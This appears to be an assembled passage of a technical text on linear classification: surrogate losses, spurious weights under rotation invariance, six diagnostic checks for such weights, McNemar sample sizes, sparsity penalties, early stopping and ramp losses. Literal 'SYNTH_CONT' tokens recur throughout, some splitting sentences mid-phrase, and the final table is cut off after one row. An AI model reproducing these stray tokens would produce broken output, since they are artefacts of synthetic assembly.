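The square loss does better than the logistic loss here, although the log-odds are exactly linear. According to Mignacco and colleagues, Mai and Liao proved in 2019 that no unpenalised convex loss does better than the square loss on equal clusters. Logistic regression uses only how the labels depend on the features. With Gaussian clusters, the distribution of the features also carries information about the best direction, and least squares uses it. The logistic loss did slightly better in the first example, where the features formed a single normal cloud.

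For Δ = 1, the square loss has t² = 2/(n/d − 1), while the best possible classifier has t² = d/n. At 100 cases per feature, the square loss has an error 0.2 percentage points above that of the Bayes rule. At one case per feature, t is infinite and the classifier does no better than chance. With still fewer cases, the error falls again, which is called double descent. The error curves for the logistic and hinge losses have a milder kink at the point where the data become separable. With fewer cases than that, as the penalty tends to zero, the two errors converge to the same value.

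When the clusters are equal, a strong penalty on the length of the weights can remove the entire gap to the best possible classifier. As in the worked case with label noise, the penalty turns the weights towards the solution of the unhinged loss, which is the average of y·x. Averaging treats the noise as uncorrelated, as it is in this model, whereas least squares has to estimate the correlations from the data.

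This result holds only when the clusters are exactly equal in size. Otherwise, an extremely strong penalty leaves only the intercept, and the classifier assigns every case to the larger cluster. A moderate penalty works better, but its error stays slightly above the best possible. The average of y·x still reaches the best possible error if the intercept is set separately.

The remaining 1.1 points are unavoidable only under the model's assumption that every direction is equally likely to join the centres. If the user knows that most features are irrelevant, a method that uses this knowledge can achieve lower error.

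### Sampled labels and rotation

Many standard methods cannot use such knowledge, even when there are more cases than features. In *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026) study a problem with d independent standard normal features and log-odds w*·x, where w* has length 1 and only s non-zero entries, so the Bayes rule ignores the other d − s features.

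Ghosh and colleagues first separate the effect of the labels from that of the features. Suppose each training case came with its true probability η(x) instead of a label. The gradient of the logistic loss would be zero at w*, because the predicted and true probabilities match in every case. If n is at least d and no feature is a linear combination of the others, w* is the only minimiser, so the irrelevant features get zero weight. With sampled labels, the gradient at w* is a sum of random terms that almost never cancel exactly. The spurious weights therefore come from replacing a probability such as 0.7 with a label of +1 or −1. They also define an intermediate case with m sampled labels for each x. In the large-sample approximation, averaging these labels divides the variance of each spurious weight by m.

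For a fixed number of features d, the data are very unlikely to be separable as n grows. The paper states this too strongly, for every n greater than d and with constants that depend only on the length of w*. The constants in the proof also depend on d. At d/n = 0.6, for example, separation is almost certain by Candès and Sur's theorem.

The main argument relies on rotation invariance. A method is rotation-invariant if its prediction for a new case stays the same when the training features and that case are rotated together. Gradient descent on the weights of a linear classifier has this property when it starts from zero, because a margin depends only on the inner product of the weights and the features. The argument applies to the hinge, logistic and exponential losses, including when training penalises the length of the weight vector or stops early. It also covers neural networks with a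 fully connected input layer whose random starting weights favour no direction.

Sparsity, by contrast, depends on the axes, because a rotation can turn a weight vector with one non-zero entry into one with d non-zero entries. Since normal features have the same distribution after any rotation, a rotation-invariant method has the same expected loss for w* as for every rotated copy of it. Its expected loss is therefore at least that of the best predictor when the direction of w* is drawn uniformly at random.

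After n cases, that predictor is still uncertain about the direction. There are d − 1 ways to tilt a vector of fixed length, and the data leave a variance of order 1/n in each, whether or not the features involved are relevant. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting excess logistic risk is at least

c·(d − 1)/n

for some constant c, once n is large enough relative to d. In the proof, they equate the excess risk of the best predictor with that of a weight vector drawn at random from the remaining possibilities. For large n the random draw has about twice the excess risk, which affects the constant but not the order. The large-sample value for the best predictor is (d − 1)/(2n).

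Earlier papers showed that rotation-invariant methods struggle with sparse targets when there are fewer cases than features. The new bound shows that they still struggle when there are more cases than features, and that sampling the labels is enough to cause this.

### Weights written as products

A small change to gradient descent breaks the rotation invariance. Ghosh and colleagues write each weight as a product, wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, and run gradient descent on u and v from small equal starting values. The classifier is still linear, but each weight now changes at a rate proportional to its own size:

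rate of change of wᵢ ∝ −|wᵢ| × (slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ).

Small weights therefore grow exponentially at first. A core weight's growth rate depends on its true value, while an irrelevant weight's depends only on sampling noise and is at most of order √(log d / n). After a time of order log d, the core weights have approached their true values and the irrelevant ones are still close to their starting values. Stopping then gives a nearly sparse classifier, but the irrelevant weights would eventually grow if training continued.

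If u and v start equal, they stay equal, so no weight can become negative. The analysis assumes all the core weights are positive. If their signs are unknown, a user could enter each feature twice, with opposite signs.

Ghosh and colleagues give the excess logistic risk of this method as order s·log(d)/n. For s = 5 and d = 10,000, s·log(d) is about 46, so the potential reduction in excess risk is large. But the theorem behind this rate is weaker, because it bounds the squared distance between the trained weights and w* by three terms, only one of which shrinks as n grows.

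One of the remaining terms falls with d, and the other is ε², where ε = 1 − 4·E[η(1 − η)]. When w* has length 1, ε is about 0.17 and ε² about 0.03, so the bound allows an excess logistic risk of 0.004 however many cases there are. The excess risk of ordinary logistic regression falls below that level at about 130 cases per feature, so the theorem does not show an advantage for the product method beyond that point. The ε² term comes from replacing the changing curvature of the loss with fixed upper and lower limits, so it may reflect the proof more than the method.

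The theorem also requires far more data than the 1,000 cases used in the experiments. For five core features and 50 features in total, its guarantee requires at least 230,000 cases to hold with 95% probability.

In those experiments, training stopped at the best validation result for both ordinary logistic regression and the product method. The product method had the lower validation error, and its irrelevant weights stayed small while the core weights grew. When Ghosh and colleagues varied d and averaged over ten data sets, the ordinary method's excess logistic risk grew roughly in proportion to d, while the product method's grew much more slowly. These results support the predicted rates at sizes the theorem does not cover.

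The gap persisted when the features had unequal variances, but the ordinary method's risk grew more slowly than d, because errors in the weights of low-variance features have little effect on the score. Ghosh and colleagues have no lower bound for that case.

### From logistic risk to errors

All of these bounds concern excess logistic risk. A lower bound on this risk does not in general imply extra errors, because weights that are too large but otherwise correct also raise it. The general upper bound from calibration is too loose to help much. With d = 50 and n = 1,000, ordinary logistic regression has an excess logistic risk of about 0.025, and at that level the bound allows 22 percentage points of extra errors.

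The Gaussian cost formula gives a much more precise answer. For log-odds of slope 1, the large-sample excess 0-1 risk of ordinary logistic regression is about

0.48·(d − 1)/n,

or 2.4 percentage points in this example. Logistic regression on the five core features alone would make only about 0.2 points of extra errors. The coefficient is higher than the earlier 0.33 because the labels are noisier.

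The rotation argument also works for the 0-1 loss, since a rotation-invariant method has the same error rate for every rotated copy of w*. For large n, the best predictor without prior information about the direction of w* has the same leading term in its extra error, 0.48·(d − 1)/n. This is a large-sample calculation, not a theorem in the paper, but it means that no rotation-invariant method can do noticeably better when there are many cases per feature.

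The upper bound also extends to 0-1 risk. If the squared distance between the trained weights and w* is D, with D below 1, the tilt satisfies t² ≤ D/(1 − D), so the excess 0-1 risk is at most about 0.1·D/(1 − D). The part of the bound that shrinks with n therefore shrinks at the same rate for 0-1 risk as for logistic risk, and the ε² term alone adds about 0.3 percentage points to the bound on excess 0-1 risk.

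## Finding the cause in a trained classifier

A weight on a feature that the Bayes rule seems to ignore can come from the population minimiser, from separable data or from a small sample, and the weight alone doesn't show which. Six checks help tell these causes apart. They require the training data, the ability to retrain, and held-out cases.

Several of the checks below use an earlier example, in which x₁ takes the values ±1 and ±5 and x₂ equals the sign of x₁ in 95% of cases. The Bayes rule ignores x₂, but logistic regression gives it a weight of 0.73, which raises the error from 15% to 16.5%.

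### Check 1: is the training set separable?

This check comes first because separable data change the meaning of the later results. If a linear classifier makes no training errors, the data are separable, but a few errors don't prove that they aren't, since training may have stopped too early. A linear program settles the question by maximising the sum of the margins, with each weight and the intercept limited to between −1 and 1 and every margin at least zero. If the maximum is zero, the logistic loss has a minimiser. If it is positive, some weights can grow without limit.

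The program also finds quasi-complete separation, where some cases stay exactly on the boundary. Rusch, Sablica and Hornik (2026), in *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall*, give an example from a survey of 659 people about trips to a Texas lake. Everyone who had paid the annual user fee had made a trip. Logistic regression gave the fee a weight of 15.98, with a standard error of 603 and a p-value of 0.98. An analyst who trusted the p-value might wrongly drop the fee as unimportant. Their R package, divoRce, runs the test and lists the features and cases responsible. With very many features, the linear program can become hard to solve, according to *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models* (2019).

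Separability in a sample doesn't prove separability in the population. In simulations for *Randomization-based Inference for MCP-Mod* (2024), a paper on dose-finding trials, complete separation occurred in 18% of samples of 49 patients, 3.4% of samples of 98, and no samples of 490.

If the data are separable, running the program again without the suspected feature shows whether the other features are enough to label every training case correctly. If they are, the suspected feature's weight reflects how the algorithm chose among separating classifiers. Training a hundred times longer then helps to distinguish the two skews described earlier, because the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight keeps falling towards zero under statistical skew but levels off under geometric skew.

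### Check 2: refit without the feature

The next step is to retrain the classifier without the suspected feature and compare its surrogate loss and 0-1 error on held-out cases with those of the original. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016) calls this approach leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.

In the running example, removing x₂ raises the logistic loss from 0.428 to 0.451 but lowers the error from 16.5% to 15%. This indicates that the classifier uses x₂ because it reduces the surrogate loss, even though it increases the error. If removing a feature raises the loss and leaves the error unchanged, the feature probably affects only confidence, like smoking in the medical example. If both fall, the feature's weight was probably due to sampling noise. If both rise, the linear classifier needs the feature, although the Bayes rule may not.

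*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) proves that a rise in the loss shows the feature carries information of its own if both models are the best of any form. Linear models often aren't, so a rise in their loss isn't enough to show this. In the running example, the loss rises even though x₂ adds no information about the label once x₁ is known.

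Correlated features cause the opposite problem. If two features are copies of each other, removing either one changes nothing, however heavily the classifier relies on the pair. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion in *Feature Importance* (2023), but they still recommend a version of LOCO as the simplest and most reliable measure. An extreme case is Madelon, an artificial data set described in *The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011). Its twenty relevant features are five coordinates and fifteen linear combinations of them, so removing any single one does not hurt the best possible classifier.

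The remedy is to remove suspected features as a group. Sampling noise makes this necessary even when the features are independent. In the earlier example with 10,000 cases, the 100 irrelevant features together add 0.33 percentage points of error. Each adds about 0.003 points, which is too little to detect with an ordinary test set.

### How many test cases the comparison needs

When two classifiers agree on a case, both are right or both are wrong, so the case says nothing about which is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the disagreements. If the first classifier alone is right on b cases and the second alone on c, the statistic is

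(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the required number of test cases. For 80% power at the 5% level, it is equivalent to

N = 7.85·(d − δ²)/δ²,

where d is the share of cases on which the classifiers disagree and δ is the true difference in error. The table applies it to earlier examples, comparing each classifier with one that gives the ignored feature no weight.

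| Example | Disagreement | True difference | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian features, t = 0.1, log-odds 2x₁ | 3.2% | 0.2 points | 62,800 |
| Gaussian features, t = 0.1, constant label noise | 3.2% | 1.8 points | 770 |
| Feature standing in for a curve | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 860 |
| Confidence feature with extreme values | 1.0% | 0.46 points | 3,700 |

In the first row, the two classifiers would disagree on about 2,000 of the 62,800 cases, and the better one would be right on roughly 1,070 of those. Only the disagreements need labels, so someone with plenty of unlabelled cases could run this test by labelling about 2,000. Testing the classifiers on separate sets would take about 670,000 cases for each classifier.

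Counting disagreements needs no labels, so a user can estimate d before deciding how much labelling to pay for. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) uses a similar idea to revise the size of a clinical trial without unblinding it. The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest difference that a fixed test set can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives this as about 2.8·√(d/N) for 80% power. With 10,000 cases and 3.2% disagreement, it is 0.5 percentage points, so a non-significant result would not rule out a 0.2-point increase in error.

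Some common choices make the test weaker or the required sample larger. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional test and the continuity-corrected version have noticeably less power than the plain version above or the mid-p version, and the mid-p version suits small counts. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs of classifiers roughly doubles the required sample. Related test cases can increase it far more. In one of Kotawala's comparisons of language models, allowing for similar results on questions from the same subject raised the requirement from 432 questions to 13,621.

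The conclusion also applies only to the two classifiers tested. Another training sample could produce different weights, so testing a claim about the training method also requires repeating the training on other samples.

### Check 3: refit at several sample sizes

One can train on random subsets of increasing size, several times at each size, and plot the average held-out error with and without the suspected features. The gap between the curves shrinks if it comes from sampling noise and levels off if it comes from the population minimiser. In the example with 100 irrelevant features, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 40,000 cases reduces the extra error from 0.33 to 0.08 points, but in the running example the extra 1.5 points would remain.

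Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, distinguish two patterns in which the error rises with more data. In peaking, the error rises for a while and then recovers, often where the number of cases is close to the number of features. In dipping, it rises and never recovers. Dipping requires both a mismatch between the training loss and the error being measured and a model class too limited for the problem. For the losses here, a class that contains the Bayes rule can still be too limited if it lacks the ideal score. Plotting the held-out surrogate loss helps tell the patterns apart, because in dipping this loss can keep falling while the error rises.

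Such curves are uncommon for the methods discussed here. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, tested learning curves on a large collection of data sets and found that about 14% departed significantly from a steady fall in error with diminishing returns. The figures were 5.3% for logistic regression and 5.7% for linear SVMs, against 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis. These counts include every kind of significant departure, so dipping alone is rarer. Their test compares every pair of sample sizes and corrects for the number of comparisons. Comparing only neighbouring sizes can miss a slow rise.

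This check can confuse sampling noise with geometric skew, because both fade as the sample grows. In the earlier example where 0.2% of cases reveal the problem, a sample of 500 has a 37% chance of containing none of those cases, and a sample of 2,000 has a 2% chance. If the strength of a weight penalty relative to the average loss stays fixed, the penalty's effect persists at every sample size and can be mistaken for a property of the loss, so it is worth repeating the experiment with a weaker penalty.

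### Check 4: add non-linear terms in the core features

If the classifier is using the suspected feature to approximate a curve in the log-odds, adding a term for that curve should remove the feature's weight. In the running example, adding x₁³ reduces the weight on x₂ from 0.73 to zero, because the score 1.43x₁ − 0.039x₁³ matches the log-odds at all four values of x₁. Adding x₁² instead would change nothing, because the problem is symmetric and x₁² is the same on both sides of the boundary. An unchanged weight may therefore mean only that the user added the wrong term.

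A penalty can also hide the effect. On the six noisy points, a cubic could again match the log-odds exactly, but only with weights of about 220 and −218, which most penalties would prevent. Adding the sign of x₁ instead would give the same match with a weight of 2.2.

A fall in the weight also doesn't prove that the population minimiser was the cause. In the separable example with near and far cases, adding the sign of x₁ lowers the max-margin weight on x₂ from 0.67 to 0.16. Check 1 distinguishes the two situations.

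If the suspected feature still has weight, the next terms to try are non-linear functions of that feature. In the example where extreme values of x₂ have no more effect than ordinary ones, terms in x₁ cannot help, but replacing x₂ with its sign removes the extra errors, even though the feature keeps its weight.

### Check 5: does the feature ever move η across 1/2?

The first four checks examine linear classifiers and don't test whether the Bayes rule ignores the suspected feature. One way to test this is to estimate η with a flexible model, hold each case's core features fixed, and replace the suspected feature with values that occur with those core features. If the estimate never crosses 1/2, the Bayes rule probably ignores the feature. In the medical example, smoking never moves the probability of illness across 1/2.

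Tabular foundation models, which learn from many (often synthetic) tables before seeing the user's data, are good candidates for the flexible model. In *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026) found that they were generally as good as boosted trees at recovering the true importance of features, and often better. But the simulations were of regression, and none of the definitions of importance depended on whether a feature moves the class probability across 1/2, so smoking would count as important under most of them.

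This check needs accurate probabilities, and a model can classify well without them. In *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026), logistic regression ranked slightly ahead of TabPFN, one of these foundation models, on accuracy but behind it on log loss and calibration. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) cautions that calibration can be worse when real data differ from the synthetic data used in pretraining.

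Errors in the estimate of η create false crossings of 1/2. Suppose η is 0.6 for non-smokers with a positive test, and the estimate is the share of them who are ill. With 25 such patients, that share is below one half about 15% of the time, and with 100 patients about 2% of the time. Checking many combinations of features will therefore turn up some false crossings. Those where η is close to 1/2 matter little, because changing a prediction there adds few errors.

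A safer version is to train two flexible classifiers, one with the feature and one without, and compare their errors using the paired test. If both models fit well and removing the feature raises the error, the Bayes rule uses that feature. If the error stays the same, the Bayes rule ignores the feature or another feature can replace it.

### Check 6: shuffle the feature or reverse its correlation

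The last check keeps the classifier fixed and shuffles the feature's values among the held-out cases, which breaks the feature's relation to everything else. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that for linear regression with square loss, the average rise in loss is proportional to the squared weight times the feature's variance, so shuffling adds almost no new information. The 0-1 error is more informative because it depends on whether predictions change.

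But a large rise in error after shuffling a feature doesn't mean the feature was helping. Shuffling x₂ in the running example raises the error from 16.5% to 30%, although retraining without x₂ would lower it from 16.5% to 15%. On the six noisy points, shuffling x₂ lowers the error from 50% to 32.5%.

Shuffling correlated features also creates cases that could never occur, such as the pregnant men in Hooker and Mentch's illustration. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on data with two almost identical features, x₁ and x₂, that were unrelated to the target. The model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which had almost no effect until shuffling made the two features' values differ. Both features then looked important.

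Restricted shuffles, such as those in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), are meant to keep the new cases realistic. A fully conditional shuffle draws x₂ from its distribution given the core features. If x₂ is independent of the label given those features, the shuffled data have the same distribution as the originals, so the shuffle cannot detect the harm studied here. On the six noisy points, the error stays at 50% and x₂ appears irrelevant, even though its weight causes 40 percentage points of that error.

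A better way to find out what happens if a correlation reverses is to use real cases where it fails. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, selects cases that contain a cue but not its usual label. It then tests whether the classifier predicts the usual label more often in these cases than when the cue is absent.

That comparison can wrongly flag a cue the classifier ignores if the cue is correlated with a core feature. Suppose the label equals x₁ except for 10% noise, the cue x₂ equals x₁ in 95% of cases, and the classifier uses x₁ alone. When x₂ is +1 and the label is −1, the classifier predicts +1 in 68% of cases, because most of these cases have x₁ = +1 and a noisy label. When x₂ and the label are both −1, it predicts +1 in only 0.6%. Comparing cases with the same core features would remove this difference. *UNMASK* uses the test only to screen cues before generating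 altered texts.

### Causes and expected results

The table applies when there is enough test data to detect the differences. "Loss" and "error" refer to held-out cases, and the last column refers to an unrestricted shuffle.

| Cause of the weight | 1. Separable? | 2. Refit without it | 3. More training data | 4. Non-linear core terms | 5. Moves η across 1/2? | 6. Shuffle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
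| Harmless confidence feature | No | Loss rises, error unchanged | Weight stays | Weight stays | No | Error unchanged |
| Confidence feature with overstated effect | No | Loss rises, error falls | Extra errors stay | Weight stays | No | Error usually rises |
| Stand-in for a curve | No | Loss rises, error falls | Extra errors stay | Weight falls | No | Error rises or falls |
| Stand-in for a product of core features | No | Both rise | Weight stays | Weight falls | No | Error rises |
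| Penalty on correlated features | Either | Loss rises, error falls | Extra errors stay until penalty is relaxed | Weight stays | No | Error rises |
| Choice among separating classifiers | Yes | Error unchanged or lower | Often fades as rare cases appear | Weight may fall | No | Error often rises |
| Sampling noise | Only with many features | Both fall when the group goes | Weight shrinks | No consistent change | No | Error unchanged |
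| Feature is core after all | Either | Both usually rise | Weight stays | Weight usually stays | Yes | Error usually rises |

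## Choosing what to change

The simplest change is to delete the feature and retrain, and the refit in Check 2 shows how that affects the error. Deletion isn't always best, because the feature may improve the predicted probabilities or a linear classifier may need it. When hundreds of weak features are suspect, it may also be unclear which ones to drop. The table gives an alternative for each cause.

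| Cause of the weight | First change to try | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless confidence feature | None | None while its relation to the label is stable |
| Confidence feature with overstated effect | Cap or transform the feature | Loses any real effect beyond the cap |
| Stand-in for a curve or product | Add the missing term | More weights to estimate |
| Stand-in, but the missing term is unknown | Use a bounded loss | Harder optimisation, no probabilities |
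| Penalty on correlated features | Weaken the penalty | Noisier weights |
| Choice among separating classifiers | Use margin control, or collect cases where feature and label disagree | Tuning, or new data |
| Sampling noise | Use a sparsity penalty or stop training early | May lose weak core features |

### When to leave the weight alone

A feature's weight can stay if it changes no predictions, someone needs the probabilities, and the feature's relation to the label is stable. In the medical example, patients with a positive test have a 0.9 probability of illness if they smoke and 0.6 if they don't. The Bayes rule ignores smoking only because its threshold is 1/2. Suppose treatment has side effects, so a doctor treats only patients whose probability of illness exceeds 0.7. With smoking in the model, the doctor treats smokers with a positive test but not non-smokers. Without it, if half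 the patients with a positive test smoke, the model gives them all 0.75 and the doctor treats them all.

Accurate probabilities also limit the extra errors, whatever the weights. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, use the inequality

excess 0-1 risk ≤ 2 × (root mean square error of the predicted probabilities).

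They state this bound for correctly specified logistic regression, but it holds for any classifier that predicts the label with the higher estimated probability. The reasoning is the same as for the earlier bound on estimates within δ of η. If the estimated probabilities are off by 0.01 on this measure, the classifier's error rate is at most 2 percentage points above the Bayes rule's.

Stability matters because a change in η can turn an ignored feature into a core one. If the probability of illness for non-smokers with a positive test fell from 0.6 to 0.4, the old classifier would make 20 extra errors per 100 such patients and would need retraining on new data.

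### Adding terms to the score

When a classifier uses a feature only as a substitute for a missing nonlinear term, adding that term to the score removes the need for the feature. One well-chosen term adds only one weight to fit. A user who doesn't know which term is missing might add every square and pairwise product, which for 20 features means 210 new terms. Adding all the cubic terms means another 1,540.

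Each useless term adds sampling error. In the earlier Gaussian example with log-odds of 2x₁, each irrelevant feature added about 0.33/n to the 0-1 risk. At that rate, 210 useless terms add 0.7 percentage points with 10,000 cases and roughly 7 points with 1,000. The full set would remove the 1.5 points of extra error in the running example, but it would reduce error overall only above about 4,600 cases. These figures are rough because squares and products are not independent normal features.

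Adding terms can also make the training set separable by chance, which replaces one cause of spurious weight with another. For example, 20 features give 1,770 linear, quadratic and cubic terms, which would almost certainly separate 1,000 training cases.

Kernel methods use very many non-linear terms without requiring the user to list them. They control sampling error by penalising the weights, but the penalty can rule out steep functions such as the cubic for the six noisy points. Trees represent jumps easily but need many splits to follow a smooth slope. *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, by Ji, Li and Telgarsky, proves that a network with one hidden layer, trained on the logistic loss and stopped early, can get arbitrarily close to both the Bayes risk and the true probabilities for general distributions, including those with noisy labels.

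### Sparsity penalties

An ℓ1 penalty adds λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the average loss. Without a penalty, a feature gets zero weight only if the derivative of the average loss with respect to that weight is exactly zero. With the ℓ1 penalty, it gets zero weight if that derivative is between −λ and λ. An ℓ2 penalty, on the squared length of the weight vector, has no such range because its own derivative is zero at a zero weight, so it shrinks the weights of noise features but doesn't make them zero.

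In the example with log-odds of 2x₁, 100 irrelevant features and 10,000 cases, sampling noise makes the derivative of the average loss with respect to each irrelevant weight vary. Near the true weights, its standard deviation is √(0.151/n), or about 0.004. Setting λ = 0.012 therefore excludes each irrelevant feature with a probability of about 99.8%. It also lowers the weight on x₁ from 2 to about 1.8, which makes the probabilities less extreme but doesn't change the predicted classes. With several core features, the penalty can distort the ratios between their weights or remove a weak feature. Refitting the selected features without the penalty undoes the shrinkage but can't restore a feature the penalty removed.

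Correlation makes selection harder. Suppose x₂ adds no information about the label once the core features are known, and its mean given the core features is linear in them, with coefficients c₁, c₂ and so on. At the best penalised score that uses only core features, the derivative for each non-zero core weight is −λ times the sign of that weight. The derivative for x₂ is then −λ times the sum of each coefficient cᵢ times the sign of its core weight. With unlimited data, x₂ therefore stays out if

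|c₁·sign(w₁) + c₂·sign(w₂) + …| ≤ 1.

Statisticians call the corresponding condition for linear regression the irrepresentable condition.

The redundant pair from Nilsson and colleagues is a borderline case. Because x₂ is x₁ plus noise, the coefficient is exactly 1, and sampling error would cause x₂ to be selected in about half of finite samples. Scaling both features to variance 1 lowers the coefficient to 0.87, which leaves some margin for sampling error.

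The condition can also fail outright. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent core features with variance 1 and equal positive weights, and let x₃ be 0.7x₁ + 0.7x₂ plus a little noise. The sum is 1.4, so x₃ gets a weight unless the penalty is strong enough to remove every feature. One unit of weight on x₃ contributes nearly the same amount to the classifier's score as 0.7 on each core feature, at a penalty of λ instead of 1.4λ. If the core weights had opposite signs, the sum would be zero and x₃ would get no weight.

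A sparsity penalty is also an unreliable way to remove a stand-in. In the running example, where x₁ takes the values ±1 and ±5, the classifier drops x₂ once λ reaches about 0.083. The weight on x₁ is then 0.45, so every prediction matches the Bayes rule. But if the user first scales x₁ to variance 1, as is common, the classifier keeps x₂ until λ is about 0.30, by which point the penalty has almost removed x₁ too.

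Limiting the number of non-zero weights avoids both the shrinkage and the dependence on units, but finding the best subset can require a very large search. *Modeling with Categorical Features via Exact Fusion and Sparsity Regularisation* (2026) extends its sparse method for categorical features to logistic regression by repeatedly minimising a quadratic upper bound on the loss. This finds good solutions but not necessarily the best one. Ghosh and colleagues favour sparse weights in another way, by writing each weight as a product.

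### Stopping gradient descent early

Early stopping also reduces sampling noise. The main evidence for this in logistic regression comes from Wu and colleagues, who assume normal features, possibly with unequal variances, and log-odds that are exactly linear with weights w*. They focus mainly on noisy labels and data with at least as many independent features as cases. Such a training set is almost certainly separable, so gradient descent from zero eventually approaches the max-margin direction.

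Their first theorem picks the k directions that contribute most to the log-odds. It stops training when the loss first falls to the training loss of w* restricted to those directions. With high probability, the excess logistic risk is then at most of order

√(max(1, V·L²)·log²(n)/n) + R.

Here V is the total variance of the features, L is the length of the restricted weights, and R is the variance of the part of the log-odds left out. A larger k leaves out less of the log-odds but usually increases the sampling error. If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms tend to zero, and so do the error in the probabilities and the excess 0-1 risk.

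If w* has finite length, a second theorem gives a faster rate when training stops later. For d uncorrelated features with equal variances, the excess logistic risk is then of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

Training to convergence gives much worse probabilities. As the weights grow, every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1, and the logistic risk on new cases tends to infinity. If the true log-odds are 2x₁, for example, predicting only probabilities of 0 and 1 gives a root mean square error of at least 0.27 in the probabilities.

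The result for 0-1 risk is narrower. It assumes that few directions affect the label and that the number of features is of order n·log n. Every classifier that fits all the training labels, including the max-margin classifier, then has an excess 0-1 risk of at least order 1/√(log n). Halving this bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Under mild conditions, early stopping achieves a small excess risk with only polynomially many cases.

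That contrast doesn't describe adding cases to a fixed set of features, since the theorem requires the number of features to grow with n.

Wu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 1,000 cases and 2,000 features, only 100 of which affected the label. Logistic risk and error were both low at a suitable stopping time, and both rose as gradient descent began to fit every training label. In a related setting, *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) proves a lower bound on the worst-case excess 0-1 risk of any method, and early stopping can be judged against that bound.

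The stopping times in the theorems depend on w*, which a user doesn't know, so in practice the user would choose a time with held-out cases. On the six noisy points, gradient descent on the logistic loss first moves almost entirely along x₁. By direct calculation, it misclassifies the penalizers only after the step size times the number of steps reaches about 800. Stopping before then gives the Bayes rule's predictions, but the held-out logistic loss keeps falling past that point, so the user would have to choose the stopping time by held-out error. If the log-odds aren't linear, the first theorem still bounds the excess logistic risk over linear scores, but it no longer guarantees accurate probabilities or few extra errors.

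Early stopping resembles an ℓ2 penalty. Wu and colleagues compare the weights found by gradient descent with those that minimise the loss plus λ/2 times the squared length of the weights, where λ = 1/(step size × number of steps). For any smooth convex loss and small enough steps, the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. The guarantee is loose because two classifiers 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of cases when the features are standard normal.

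On separable data, the two directions converge as training continues and the penalty weakens. The distance between the weight vectors also tends to zero if the cases that determine the max-margin classifier span the same space as all the cases. Otherwise the distance can grow without limit, as Wu and colleagues show in a two-case example. The result is tighter for linear regression, where *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) cites a proof that early stopping has at most 1.69 times the risk of the matching ℓ2 penalty. Wu and colleagues say their upper bounds also apply to ℓ2-penalised logistic regression, so a user can choose whichever method is easier to tune.

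### Losses with a ceiling

Sparsity and early stopping mainly address sampling noise. On the six noisy points, the problem is that flipped labels at the far points pull on the classifier. A case's pull equals the steepness of the loss at its margin. For a badly misclassified case, this is 1 for the hinge loss, nearly 1 for the logistic loss, and unlimited for the exponential loss. A bounded loss must flatten at very negative margins, so such a case eventually has little or no pull.

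The ramp loss is the hinge loss with a ceiling. With the ceiling at 2, it is

φ(m) = min(2, max(0, 1 − m)).

At each of the six points, the expected ramp loss is 1 − 0.8m for true margins m between −1 and 1, and 0.2 for larger margins. The weights (100, 0) give every point a true margin of at least 1, so the overall expected loss is 0.2, the lowest any function can achieve. Every minimiser therefore matches the Bayes rule. The hinge solution, (1, 19.8), has a ramp loss of 0.675, which falls steadily as w₁ rises by 5 for each unit taken off w₂. But only a very weak penalty on the length of the weight vector would allow this improvement.

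The ramp loss makes training a non-convex problem, so it can stop at a local minimum. *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) describes this as the general trade-off for bounded losses. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) states that the ramp-loss SVM has no well-established dual problem, the alternative form that many SVM solvers use. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), is smooth, unlike the ramp, but it is also non-convex.

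Making the ramp steeper in stages brings the loss closer to the 0-1 loss. Huang (2026), in *Cross-Audit Projection for Model Risk Prediction*, shrinks the ramp's width by a factor of 0.8 at each stage. Within a stage, the algorithm repeatedly replaces the concave part of the loss with a tangent and solves the resulting linear program. Each step improves the solution, but the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

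*A more robust boosting algorithm* (Freund, 2009) introduces RobustBoost, whose loss changes during training and ends close to a step function. As training proceeds, cases far on the wrong side of the boundary lose their influence. Freund tested it on Long and Servedio's binary-feature data, with 800 training cases and 10% label noise. Measured against the true labels, the training error was 24.3% for AdaBoost, 22.6% for LogitBoost and 5.5% for RobustBoost. RobustBoost's error fell to 0.9% when its target was a positive margin rather than just a correct prediction.

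*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) repeats the comparison with 1,600 training cases and separate test cases. It also includes BrownBoost, an earlier algorithm of the same kind. The table gives test error against the true labels.

| Label noise | AdaBoost | Logistic loss | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
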